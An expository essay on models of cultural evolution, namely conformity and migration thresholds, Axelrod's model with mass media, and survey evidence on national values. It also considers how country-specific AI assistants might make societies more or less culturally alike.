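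Larger samples make the same bias more powerful, because they reveal the true majority more reliably. Suppose three variants have shares of 20%, 50% and 30%. Learners who observe ten people and always follow the majority adopt the most common variant 71.5% of the time. If they observe a hundred, they adopt it 99% of the time. (The paper gives these shares as those of the ten people observed, but its results only fit shares in the whole society. Its text also once prints a = 0 for complete conformity where it means a = 1.)

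Another parameter, assortation (r), describes learning only from one's own kind. With probability r, all the people a learner observes hold the same variant. The learner then has no majority and minority to choose between, so conformity has no effect.

Mesoudi treats 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 as low, typical and high values of m. The typical value is close to the foreign-born share of the British and American populations in 2015, which was about 13% in both, and the high value is close to the share in Switzerland or Australia. These shares built up over decades, so the values suit time steps of a generation better than time steps of a year.

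Without conformity, all difference between the societies disappears within about 300 steps at the low migration rate, 30 at the typical rate and 10 at the high rate. When the migration rate (m) is 0.01, a conformity strength (a) of only 0.02 is enough to keep F_ST, a measure of the difference between societies, near 0.35. At m = 0.1, a = 0.2 has the same effect if people observe five others. At m = 0.3, no amount of conformity preserves any difference if learners observe only three people, though larger samples can still preserve some. Above m = 0.5, all difference disappears.

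### The threshold for two societies

The case of two societies and three observed people is simple enough to work by hand. If all three agree, the learner does as they do. If two of the three hold a variant, the learner adopts it with probability 2/3 + a/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − a/3. *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, adds up these cases to get

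p'' = p' + a p'(1 − p')(2p' − 1)

where p' is the share after migration and p'' the share after learning. The last bracket is positive above 50% and negative below it, so majorities grow and minorities shrink.

Suppose 90% of one society and 10% of the other apologise before making a request, with m = 0.1 and a = 0.5. Migration lowers the first society's share to 86%. Conformity then adds 0.5 × 0.86 × 0.14 × 0.72, or 4.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 4 points lost to migration. The two societies settle at about 91% and 9%.

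How much conformity is needed? Let g be the gap between the two societies, which is 2p − 1 because they mirror each other. Migration multiplies the gap by 1 − m. Rewriting the learning rule in terms of g shows that conformity multiplies what is left by 1 + (a/2)(1 − g²). When the gap is small, g² is negligible, so a full step multiplies it by (1 − m)(1 + a/2). The gap survives if this product is greater than 1, which means

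a > 2m/(1 − m)

For m = 0.1, the threshold is about a = 0.22. Conformity slightly below the threshold still greatly delays the loss. At a = 0.2, a small gap shrinks by 1% per step, compared with 10% without conformity.

The threshold falls quickly as people observe more others. The same reasoning gives these values for larger samples:

| People observed (n) | Threshold for a at m = 0.01 | At m = 0.1 | At m = 0.3 |
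|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 101 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Differences between two societies are easier to preserve than differences among Mesoudi's five, partly because half of the migrants in the two-society version end up back in the society they came from. With five societies and a migration rate of m = 0.3, observing three people was not enough to preserve any differences.

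Just above the threshold, small changes in conformity have a large effect on F_ST. With m = 0.1 and n = 3, F_ST is 0 at a = 0.22, about 0.09 at a = 0.24 and 0.69 at a = 0.5. Most real traits are unlikely to fall in the narrow range of a that produces the measured average of 0.08. The average more likely combines some traits that differ greatly between societies with many that mixing has made nearly uniform. The wide range of F_ST values for individual attitudes is consistent with this.

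### Assistants as majorities, enclaves and migrants

An AI assistant could alter each of these parameters, depending on who uses which assistant. It raises *a* if it tells people what most others in their country do, or writes the way most of them do. It may also raise *n*, since a model trained on millions of texts can report what the majority does, while someone with three colleagues could only guess. Both changes help keep countries culturally different from each other and reduce variety within them.

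A migrant who keeps using the home country's assistant raises r. For example, a Japanese engineer in Seattle who still runs emails through a Japanese assistant gets less practice in the local style. This preserves cultural differences within Seattle but makes Japan and the United States more alike, because each country now contains more people who write like those in the other. Switching to the American assistant would have the opposite effect.

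A foreign assistant raises m even if nobody migrates. The table applies these changes one at a time to the two societies above. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Shares holding the variant | Cultural F_ST |
|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0.1, a = 0.5, n = 3, r = 0) | 91% and 9% | 0.69 |
| Assistants strengthen the pull of the majority (a = 0.8) | 97% and 3% | 0.89 |
| Assistants report on 101 people instead of 3 | 95% and 5% | 0.83 |
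| Half of all learning is from one's own kind (r = 0.5) | 69% and 31% | 0.14 |
| Foreign assistants add to outside influence (m = 0.15) | 82% and 18% | 0.41 |

Total variation stays the same here, so as the difference between the societies shrinks, the variation within them grows. The row for r overstates the effect migrants' assistants could have, because it applies to the whole population, not just to migrants.

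The last row assumes that influence flows equally in both directions, but a small country that adopts an American assistant has little influence in return. If the assistant always supplies the foreign variant, migration leaves p' = p(1 − m), and conformity then multiplies this by at most 1 + a/8, when p' is 75%. The local norm therefore survives only if a > 8m/(1 − m), which is four times the previous threshold. With a = 0.5, a norm that starts at 90% settles at 89% if the assistant accounts for 5% of what people copy. At 6%, the norm eventually disappears, though a government monitoring it might see almost no change for a long time.

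Mesoudi's second model has a similar tipping point. It follows a society of cooperators that receives migrants only from places where nobody cooperates. Cooperation usually either stays above 80% or vanishes. If conformity is too weak to prevent this loss, it makes cooperation vanish sooner, in about a hundred steps instead of several thousand, because conformists stop cooperating once cooperators are a minority.

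An assistant's effect also depends on which group's majority it follows. *Inferring the drivers of language change using spatial models* (2021) simulated changes in English dialects and found that migration within the country acts like a bias towards whichever variant is most common nationally. A national assistant would probably add to that bias, so that speakers in Yorkshire conform to England's majority rather than Yorkshire's.

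Minorities may not benefit from advice to follow the local majority. In the simulations in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, natural selection favoured conformity among members of the larger group. In the smaller group, conformity did no better than random copying unless the same behaviour suited both groups.

It is unclear how strongly an assistant counts as evidence of a majority. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, distinguish between counting the people who do something and counting the times it is done. If a manager receives forty apologetic emails from forty employees who all use the same assistant, a count of instances gives forty. A manager who counts people might treat the emails as one voice, but only if the manager knows about the assistant.

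### Are people conformist in this sense?

Solomon Asch's classic experiments, which *The illusion of conformity* recounts, show everyday conformity, but they aren't evidence of conformist bias as the models define it. People judged which of three lines matched a fourth. Alone, they were wrong less than 1% of the time. When a group of actors unanimously gave the same wrong answer, over a third of participants went along with it. Someone who copied a random member of the group would also have given that answer, because the group was unanimous. A test of conformist bias would need to show whether more than 60% of learners copy a 60% majority.

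Such tests have had mixed results. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reviews experiments that found the bias in adults and others that did not. In one study, three- and four-year-olds went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds were strongly conformist. Another study found no significant bias before the early teens.

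Participants in a 2012 experiment saw other people's cards and could then leave their own, with either writing or a drawing on it. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports that they tended to follow the more common type, though not disproportionately. They also slightly preferred writing. According to the paper, this preference would be enough to raise the share of written cards to roughly 80% over repeated sessions, even if every card on display at the start were a drawing.

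Communication experiments have produced similar results. *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (2014) fitted models to 64 datasets and found significant evidence of conformity in 30% of them and of a preference for better variants in 37%. People generally kept their own earlier variant unless they encountered a better one.

Researchers have also looked for conformity in how habits spread, often treating an S-shaped adoption curve as evidence of it. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* used simulations to show that such curves can arise without conformity, for instance when learners copy some individuals more than others. After critics challenged these simulations, *Bugs and features. A reply to Smaldino et al. (2017)* (2017) explained that an S-shaped curve may still come from conformity, but that researchers need to rule out other mechanisms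 before concluding that it does.

Measured differences between countries can't show how strong conformity is either. In *Bridging theory and data*, Deffner, Fedorova and colleagues (2024) simulated 3,000 people in 30 groups, then tried to recover the strength of conformity from F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, at a single moment. They could detect conformity but couldn't distinguish moderate from strong. Thirty years of data on individuals and their contacts worked much better, but few real studies have such data.

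The value of a for an ordinary habit is therefore unknown, and it probably differs between habits. This weakens Mesoudi's conclusion that acculturation is "easily strong enough" to preserve traditions at realistic rates of migration, which rests on a comparison that Mesoudi calls very loose. The direction of each parameter's effect is better established than its size.

### What later research adds

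Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, combine this theory with psychological research on migrants. They stress that people conform to those around them, who may differ from the national majority. Immigrants' values move further towards those of the wider society when few people of the same background live nearby. A large enough immigrant community forms its own local majority. This supports treating an AI assistant from the home country as a kind of enclave, since it could give even an isolated migrant some of the company such a community provides.

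Two of Kunst and Mesoudi's findings fit the model badly. Migrants most often keep parts of their old culture while adopting parts of the new one, whereas everyone in the model holds exactly one variant. Someone with two assistants could also write in both styles. Strong pressure to assimilate can also make migrants hold on more firmly to their heritage, so an assistant that keeps correcting them towards the local norm might have the same effect. Kunst and Mesoudi add that most studies ignore how the majority changes, so evidence on locals' children is still missing.

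Other researchers doubt that conformity explains why societies stay different. In the model by Manning and colleagues, everyone in every society shares a slight leaning towards some behaviours, and this leaning eventually outweighs conformity. Acerbi and de Courson similarly find, in *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, that even a weak preference determines where a culture ends up if it is always in the same direction. Assistants for different countries could supply such a leaning if they all inherited it from one base model, the general model that developers adapt for each country.

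Manning and colleagues argue that groups stay distinct because they reward members who follow the group's norms or punish those who don't. When a norm marks membership of the group, this can make similar groups diverge, as each tries to remain recognisable. An assistant can tell a newcomer what is usual, but it changes these rewards and punishments only if employers, teachers or neighbours judge people by what it says.

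The simple threshold may also fail for traits that come in degrees, such as how indirect an email is. Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023) argue in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms* that earlier results depended on treating norms as a few separate options. Much depends on whether people move towards the average or towards common clusters. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) found in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* that the cluster model often fits people's decisions better. On that model, if half a country writes very bluntly and half very politely, people would move towards one style or the other, and an assistant tuned to the national average would write in a style that hardly anyone there uses.

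Some norms survive although nearly everyone would prefer another. Yan, Li and colleagues studied Derung farmers in the village of Dizhengdang, who farm some land together and divide the harvest equally between households. Most said they would rather divide it by how much work each household had done. They also guessed correctly that the others felt the same and would approve of the change. They said they kept the old rule to follow their tradition. They would learn nothing new from an assistant that told them what most of their neighbours prefer.

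## Shared media, in models and in the record

Conformity can keep societies different only while people learn mostly from those around them. Films, television and the internet bring the same material to many societies at once, so they might make those societies more alike. Researchers often simulate the effects of media with a model that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1997. In this model, differences can last even without conformity, because people with nothing in common don't influence each other.

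### One culture or many

Axelrod's model places agents, which can stand for people or whole villages, on a square grid. Each agent's culture consists of F features, such as language, religion and taste in music, and each feature has q possible variants. The simulation starts with random variants and then repeats two steps:

1. It picks a random agent and one of the agent's four neighbours. They interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree.
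2. If they interact, the agent copies the neighbour's variant on one feature where they differ.

*Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (Peres and Fontanari, 2009) represents each culture as a string of digits. An agent with the culture 13255 and a neighbour with 13425 share three of five features, so they interact with probability 3/5. If the agent copies the neighbour's third feature, its culture becomes 13455 and the probability rises to 4/5.

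Similar neighbours influence each other, which makes them more similar. Change stops when every pair of neighbours agrees on either everything or nothing. The grid then sometimes holds a single culture and sometimes many, with sharp borders between them.

The outcome depends heavily on q, the number of possible values for each feature. González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues (2007), in *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics*, simulated a grid of 50 by 50 agents with five features (F = 5). Below about q = 25, one culture took over, and above it many survived, so diversity lasts in this model only if there is a lot of it at the start. Two random agents have nothing in common, and so cannot interact, with a probability of (1 − 1/q)^F, which is 59% at q = 10 and 82% at q = 25. About 44% of agents therefore start out unable to interact with any of their four neighbours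 at q = 25, compared with 12% at q = 10.

*Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* (Campos, Reia and Fontanari, 2025) models traits that vary by degree by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1. Two agents count as alike on a feature if they differ by no more than a tolerance d. With two features, populations broke up into many small cultures when d was below about 0.078 and ended up with a few large ones when it was above. That threshold is equivalent to about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale of indirectness.

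Using grids of up to 1,600 by 1,600, the same three physicists later found a sudden drop in the number of cultures at the threshold, from about nine per hundred agents to almost none (Reia, Campos and Fontanari, 2026, *Revisiting the non-equilibrium phase transitions of the continuous-trait Axelrod model*). They had previously thought that the number fell smoothly to almost nothing as tolerance rose. The sudden drop means that, close to the threshold, a little more tolerance can turn many cultures into near uniformity.

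### Media as a fifth neighbour

In 2001, Shibanai and colleagues added mass media to Axelrod's model and concluded that media would create differences in the long run. They had tried only one value of q, so González-Avella and colleagues tested the whole range.

In this version, an agent meets the media's message with probability B and one of its four neighbours otherwise. The message works like a fifth neighbour, with a variant for every feature. The more an agent agrees with the message, the more likely it is to copy from it, and an agent that shares nothing with the message ignores it. At B = 0.2, agents meet the message as often as they meet any one neighbour.

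The researchers compared two kinds of message. A global message contains the most common variant of each feature in the whole population. A local message contains the most common variants among one agent's own neighbours, so it differs from place to place. Both change as the population changes.

| | No media | Weak media (B = 0.0005) | Strong media (B = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few variants (q = 10) | One culture | One culture | Many cultures |
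| Many variants (q = 30) | Many cultures | Fewer cultures | More cultures than with weak media |

Weak media reduce the number of cultures at q = 30 because they disturb borders that would otherwise be permanent. Two neighbours with nothing in common can't influence each other, but if one picks up from the media a variant that the other already has, they can start to interact. Local messages were much better than global ones at starting these interactions. Change also continued for longer with local messages, which gave neighbours more time to influence each other.

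We can infer little about national media from this result. González-Avella and colleagues compare local messages to regional television, but in their model every agent receives a message based on just a few neighbours, which is closer to gossip on one street. A Japanese assistant that gives the same drafts to everyone in Japan would act as a global message within Japan.

The researchers also tried media that only filter what people learn from each other. An agent about to copy any variant other than the most common one in the population refused with probability R. Strong filtering broke up populations that would otherwise have become uniform. When agents always refused the less common variants and there were many variants, nearly every agent kept a culture of its own. A social media feed that mostly shows popular opinions may be more like this filter than like a television channel.

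### Why strong media leave some people behind

*The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) explains why a message sent to everyone produces more cultures in the model when agents encounter it more often. If agents learn only from a media message that never changes, those who share nothing with it at the start never change, and everyone else ends up with the media's culture. With five features and five variants of each, the agents who never change make up (1 − 1/5)^5, or 33%, of the population.

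Neighbours can bring these people within the media's reach. Suppose the message is 11111, one agent has the culture 23452, and a neighbour has 11452. The agent shares no features with the message but shares three with the neighbour. If the two interact, the agent may copy the neighbour's first feature and become 13452, which shares a feature with the message. But if the media have already turned the neighbour into 11111, the two have nothing in common and the agent may never change. Strong media are more likely to convert the neighbour before the two interact.

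The largest culture was always the media's, and it included more than half of the agents. The rest were in groups of about three. Strong media therefore created diversity mainly in the number of cultures, while most agents still became identical.

Peres and Fontanari also showed in 2009 that small grids can mislead. Earlier simulations suggested that a uniform population stays uniform if B is below about 0.03, but that threshold disappeared on grids of up to 3,000 by 3,000. At B = 0.01, the population looked uniform on grids of up to 600 by 600, but separate pockets survived on those larger than 1,000 by 1,000. Very few agents remain outside the main culture, though. The share is about one in a million at B = 0.01 and two in a thousand at B = 0.05, according to a formula they fitted in 2011.

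### Random changes and pressure from several neighbours

In the basic model, agents change only by copying, but real people also invent things and make mistakes. *Global culture*, by Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, added a probability r that, after each step, a randomly chosen agent's variant changes at random. When these changes were rare, they gave neighbours who had nothing in common a shared variant, and one culture took over even at high values of q. When they were frequent, new variants appeared faster than old ones could spread or die out, so the population stayed diverse.

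The switch from one culture to many occurs when the rate of random changes, r, is around 1/(N ln N), where N is the number of agents. That rate is about one change in 20,000 steps for 2,500 agents and one in 14 million for a million agents. Real countries surely produce new habits faster than that, so the model implies that their cultures should change constantly. Klemm and colleagues got the same pattern when agents copied their neighbours regardless of similarity, so Axelrod's main assumption seems to make little difference once there are random changes.

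Graded features don't solve the problem. When Campos and colleagues allowed small copying errors, large populations never settled.

Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, showed that the model moves from near uniformity to fragmentation over a narrow range of error rates. They simulated 10,000 agents with up to 84 neighbours each, adding random changes and occasional mistakes about whom to interact with. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the largest culture covered 91% of the population. At 5 in 100,000 it covered 44%, and at 20 in 100,000 it had about four members.

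They then changed one rule, so that an agent adopted the most common variant among all the neighbours influencing it at that moment instead of copying one neighbour at a time. The largest culture now covered only 2% to 6% of the population at every error rate they tried, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A single deviant agent could no longer spread its variant to its neighbours one by one, and it soon readopted theirs.

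Flache and Macy's rule is a form of conformity, so whether these cultures stay stable depends on a bias whose strength in real habits is unknown. The rule makes the model more realistic in one respect. Axelrod's original version tends to produce diversity in small populations and uniformity in large ones, which Axelrod found implausible. With the new rule and enough errors, a population of 100 became nearly uniform while larger ones stayed diverse.

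### Two societies and their media

The simulations so far have only one population. González-Avella, Cosenza and San Miguel (2012), in *A model for cross-cultural reciprocal interactions through mass media*, simulated two societies that know each other only through their media, somewhat like young people in China who follow Korean pop stars without meeting any Koreans. They split 800 agents into societies of 480 and 320. Any agent could influence any other in the same society. With probability B, an agent instead received a message containing the most common variants in the other society.

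The two societies did not always become alike. With ten features and very weak media (B = 0.001), they sometimes ended up with the same culture. In other runs, each society became uniform but their cultures differed, because people influenced each other much faster than the foreign media influenced them. With stronger media (B = 0.05) and 80 variants per feature, the largest group in each society adopted the culture in the foreign message, but a large minority could form around a different culture. In some runs, one society became uniform while the other stayed divided. Above 2,500 variants, both societies broke up into many cultures, however strong the media were.

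In this model, each country receives the other's media. Separate national media would be more like two copies of the one-population model, each with its own message. Suppose two countries' media send fixed messages that differ on all five of Peres and Fontanari's features, and people learn only from their own country's media. A third of the people in each country never change. On each feature, 67% of people end up with their own country's variant and 8% with the other country's. This gives a cultural F_ST of 0.25 between the countries.

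If the messages also converted that last third, F_ST would rise to its maximum of 1. With one message for both countries, F_ST would be 0 if a third of people could not be converted. If that single message converted everyone, there would be no variation left to measure.

### How an assistant differs from a broadcast

An AI assistant may well reach that last third. In these models, strong media create diversity because some people share nothing with the message and ignore it. Viewers can ignore a broadcast by changing the channel, but someone who needs a letter written soon may use an assistant whose style they dislike. Peres and Fontanari report that when James Kennedy dropped the rule that agents with nothing in common never interact, in 1998, every population became uniform.

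People can consult an assistant without copying it. A blunt employee in Tokyo can delete the apologies from a draft, and is perhaps more likely to do so than a colleague who already apologizes in writing. Similarity between user and assistant would then affect how much of a draft people keep, even if it didn't affect whether they asked for one. The fragmenting effect of strong media would return only if some users rejected nearly everything the assistant wrote.

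Unlike a broadcast, an assistant can also adapt to each user. One that copied a user's style perfectly would have no influence, like a neighbour who already agrees with the user on everything. One that adapted to the user's surroundings could influence the user. González-Avella and colleagues' local messages adapted in this way, and they reduced diversity more than global ones. An assistant that learned the style of a whole office might make the people in it more alike than a national assistant would, though it could also preserve differences between offices.

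AI can also change who influences whom. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes recommender systems and language models as new routes for cultural transmission, and says recommender systems also reshape the networks through which people learn. Reshaping these networks would be like choosing an agent's neighbours in Axelrod's model. Axelrod found that giving agents more neighbours greatly reduced diversity, so the connections a system made between people in different countries might matter more than anything it broadcast. If it connected only people who were already similar, it would remove the neighbours who connect different cultures.

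### Values since 1981

Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' survey answers diverged between 1981 and 2022, though we might expect convergence if global media make countries alike. According to *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, the standard deviation between countries rose by 28% across all their questions, and by 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

The World Values Survey added many countries over those years, which could produce divergence in the data even if no country's values changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. Those countries' values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but their distinctiveness did not change significantly after that. Divergence also slowed across the full sample. The slowdown coincided with the spread of social media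 and smartphones, which would fit a homogenising effect of the internet, but many other things changed in those years.

The study found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others. Countries whose citizens agreed more with each other tended to differ more from the rest of the world, as one would expect if consensus formed around different values in different countries.

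Countries can also move in the same direction while the distance between them grows. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites research by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong over about two decades, so the gap between them grew by half.

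On another question, the same two populations converged. The share of people who considered responsibility an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5. Someone who looked only at this question would have concluded that the two cultures were converging.

A smaller study did find convergence in the traits parents want their children to have. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compared about 28,000 people in 18 countries in 1995–1998 with about 30,000 in the same countries in 2010–2014. It also found that the countries generally shifted towards traits typical of rich, individualist Western countries, though at different speeds. The two studies cover different countries and years, so both results could be right. General claims about "national values" also depend on which values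 a researcher picks.

Answers from different countries also may not mean the same thing. Sokolov, in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that an influential index of values such as personal autonomy does not measure them on a comparable scale across countries. Defenders of the index reply that national averages can be informative even if individuals' answers to its questions don't correlate closely.

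Jackson and Medvedev used this index to describe which values had diverged most, but they measured the divergence question by question. Sokolov's criticism therefore applies more to their interpretation than to the divergence itself. Single questions can also mean different things in different languages, but a translation that shifts a country's answers by the same amount in every survey round doesn't create a change over time.

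None of these surveys isolates the effect of media. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart addressed foreign media more directly in *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2009), which draws on World Values Survey data from 90 societies between 1981 and 2007. They argued that several "firewalls" protect national cultures. Trade barriers and censorship keep some foreign material out, and poverty limits access to the rest. People who do see it already have values learned at home and can reject what doesn't fit.

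That last firewall resembles Axelrod's rule that people ignore messages too unlike themselves. Audiences often prefer national or regional programmes when they have a choice, so the availability of foreign media is a poor measure of how much of it people watch. An assistant would get past some of these firewalls more easily than a foreign series, because people use it in their own language for their own work.

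### Songs and spellings

Music is a useful test because streaming services offer much the same catalogue in many countries. In *Cultural Divergence in popular music* (2021), Bello and Garcia compared the charts of 39 countries over four years on Spotify and iTunes. From 2017, more songs, artists and record labels appeared in the charts, and national charts became more distinct from each other. The change began at the top of the charts and was faster there.

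An older study suggests this was not new. In *Pop Internationalism* (2013), Ferreira and Waldfogel examined music charts from 22 countries going back to 1960. Listeners had long preferred domestic music, and this preference had grown sharply in the most recent years of the data. National MTV channels and wider internet access had not reduced it.

Charts can exaggerate how far tastes have diverged. If people everywhere spread their listening across more songs, fewer songs will chart in more than one country, even if everyone likes foreign music as much as before. National charts can also contain different songs that sound alike, such as a Polish and a Brazilian version of the same American style.

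English spelling and vocabulary, by contrast, have converged toward American forms. *Mapping the Americanization of English in space and time* (2018), by Gonçalves and colleagues, used geolocated tweets along with books published in Britain and the United States. American forms dominated in most places outside Britain and had become more common within Britain too. Smaller languages face a more serious loss, since by one estimate in *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, a language dies out every ten days.

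These trends are compatible because people have different reasons to adopt a spelling, a song or a value. A British writer who switches to "color" gives up little and may gain readers, and the spellchecker may already suggest it. A Polish listener gains nothing from liking the same songs as a Canadian, and cheap distribution helps Polish musicians as well as American ones. People who change their minds about divorce or obedience can come into conflict with their parents. Assistants might therefore change wording faster than values.

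The combination fits poorly with Axelrod's model, in which sharing one feature makes people more likely to copy each other on all the rest, so shared words and television series should gradually lead to shared values. National averages can't rule this out, because the people who watch American series may be the ones whose values have become more American. But a strong and widespread effect would probably show in the averages by now.

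### Income, education and institutions

Countries where people use a lot of foreign media tend to be richer and better educated, and they often have different political institutions. Any of these differences could change values even without foreign media.

In Jackson and Medvedev's analysis, income was the only national characteristic that predicted how far a country's values were from the global norm. A general index of globalisation did not predict this, even when the analysis left out income. The link with income was clear in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 by 2020 in both Canada and Hong Kong, yet their views on homosexuality diverged. Hong Kong had passed from British to Chinese sovereignty in 1997, so a change of institutions might partly explain the divergence.

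Researchers who compare heavy and light users of foreign media could also mistake differences linked to education for effects of the media. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that better-educated people around the world tend to hold values closer to those of Western societies. Schools and universities may teach these values, or people who already hold them may stay in education longer.

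*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* offers a "seed theory" of why richer countries might diverge, in which modern life acts like water on different seeds. The theory is that wealth and technology give people more choices, and people choose according to the values they already have. A young woman with a good salary might rent a flat alone or buy a bigger one to share with her parents, depending on what seems natural where she grew up.

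The theory's main evidence comes from within China. Southern provinces traditionally grew rice, which demanded more labour and cooperation than the wheat grown in the north. The researchers built an index of collectivism from census data on divorce, living alone and living with extended family. Rice farming was not significantly related to the index in 1990, but it was by 2020, after decades of rapid growth and a move away from farming. The gap between rice and wheat provinces widened even though they had the same national government and could watch the same national television throughout.

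However, the census records how people live, which also depends on rents, the age of the population and where the jobs are. If young people leave a province to find work, more of their parents may live alone even if nobody's view of family has changed. The seed theory is plausible, but it needs evidence that separates people's choices from the conditions they face.

Even perfect surveys couldn't show what would have happened without shared media. Values might have diverged faster without foreign films or the internet. A better test would compare similar places that gained access to the same channel at different times for technical reasons. Researchers could study AI assistants the same way if a company released one in some countries a year or two before neighbouring ones.

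## Copying successful societies

In the models of media, people copy whoever resembles them, whether or not that person is doing well. Real people also copy success. If firms in one country keep their meetings short and prosper, managers elsewhere may shorten theirs. This payoff-biased copying can make societies alike even without chance or pressure to follow the majority. Migration moves two societies towards their average, whereas copying success moves both towards whichever variant seems more successful.

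### How a better norm crosses a border

The simplest case is a habit that benefits people whatever others do. If people in a poorer society keep comparing themselves with people in a richer one and adopting the habit, it eventually spreads to everyone, and nothing changes in the richer society.

Many norms benefit the people who follow them only if others follow them too. A manager who arrives on time gains little if everyone else comes twenty minutes late, so a society can be stuck with a norm that is worse for everybody. Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), showed that better norms can still spread quickly when people imitate members of other groups as well as their own. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, asks why such a norm would spread inside the new group, since it seems it would have to benefit the individuals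 who adopt it.

An example with invented numbers suggests an answer. In the poorer society, a share q of people keep the foreign norm and earn 1.5q, while the rest keep the home norm and earn 1 − q. At each step, a share m of people compare themselves with foreigners, who all earn 1.5, and copy them. Everyone else looks at a random compatriot and, if that person earns more, copies them with a probability of half the difference. Then

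change in q = m(1 − q) − ½(1 − m) × q(1 − q)(1 − 2.5q)

Until q reaches 40%, people who adopt the foreign norm earn less than their neighbours, and many switch back. At m = 0.04, the norm stalls at about 12%. At m = 0.05, enough people keep copying foreigners to carry it past 40%, after which adopters earn more than their neighbours and the norm takes over. The first adopters make a mistake, because the foreigners' success depended on everyone around them keeping the same norm, but their mistake leaves the society better off.

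Boyd and Richerson also found that a single group can end up with good norms from different groups. For example, a society could copy punctuality from one neighbour and parental leave from another.

### Seeing what works

To copy a successful society, people must see what it does, see how each practice turns out, and be able to adopt it. Seeing how each practice turns out is probably the hardest, because a successful society does thousands of things at once. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a writer who interviewed the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that by 1870 every nation was trying to copy Britain, and that this is why people around the world wear suits, play football and keep lawns. If so, they copied some things, such as lawns, that probably did not make Britain rich.

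The survey evidence for such copying is mixed. Parents' wishes for their children became more Western in one set of countries, but average values moved apart in a larger set. People may not believe that Western values made Western countries rich, or they may want to be as rich without adopting those values.

A culture-specific assistant could make successful foreign practices easier to copy, but mainly for people who already know to ask about them. It can translate a Danish hospital's guidelines into Vietnamese, explain the reasons behind them, and suggest how to adapt them to a Vietnamese ward. A hospital manager who asks it only how to run a ward may get the usual Vietnamese answer and never learn about the Danish one.

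No study seems to have measured which effect is larger, and small differences could matter. In the example above, an assistant that reduced the share of people who compare themselves with foreigners from 5% to 4% would stop the better norm from spreading. A shared assistant, by contrast, can spread its default to every country even if nobody has seen that default work better.

### Skill and the number of people to learn from

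Copying the successful also affects how much a society knows. In his model of skills such as making fishing nets, Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, has N learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. But they go wrong in different ways, and now and then a lucky mistake or an experiment makes someone better than the person they copied. The spread of their results is β. Average skill then changes at each step by

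−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With more learners, it is more likely that at least one does better than the last expert, and everyone then copies that person. Skill improves if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners, one with α/β = 8 about 1,670, and one with α/β = 9 about 4,550. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the skill with α/β = 7 but start to lose the one with α/β = 8.

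Henrich argues that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had about 4,000 inhabitants. Henrich counts roughly 800 of them as learners of any one skill, since men and women did different work. The Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

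Other archaeologists had suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in their climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, made bone-tipped arrows, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmanian history. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If Henrich's explanation were right, they should have stopped building canoes before they stopped making bone points.

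The model also depends on everybody copying the best person. Vaesen and colleagues report that the link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy their parents or the majority instead. They found eight studies that had tested the link in real societies alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risks of the local environment. Only two of them supported the link. Several laboratory experiments found that larger groups did better, but Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, in *Reply to Martens*, describe one in which they did not. That experiment deliberately left out any tendency to copy prestigious people, so the advantage of larger groups may again depend on copying the best.

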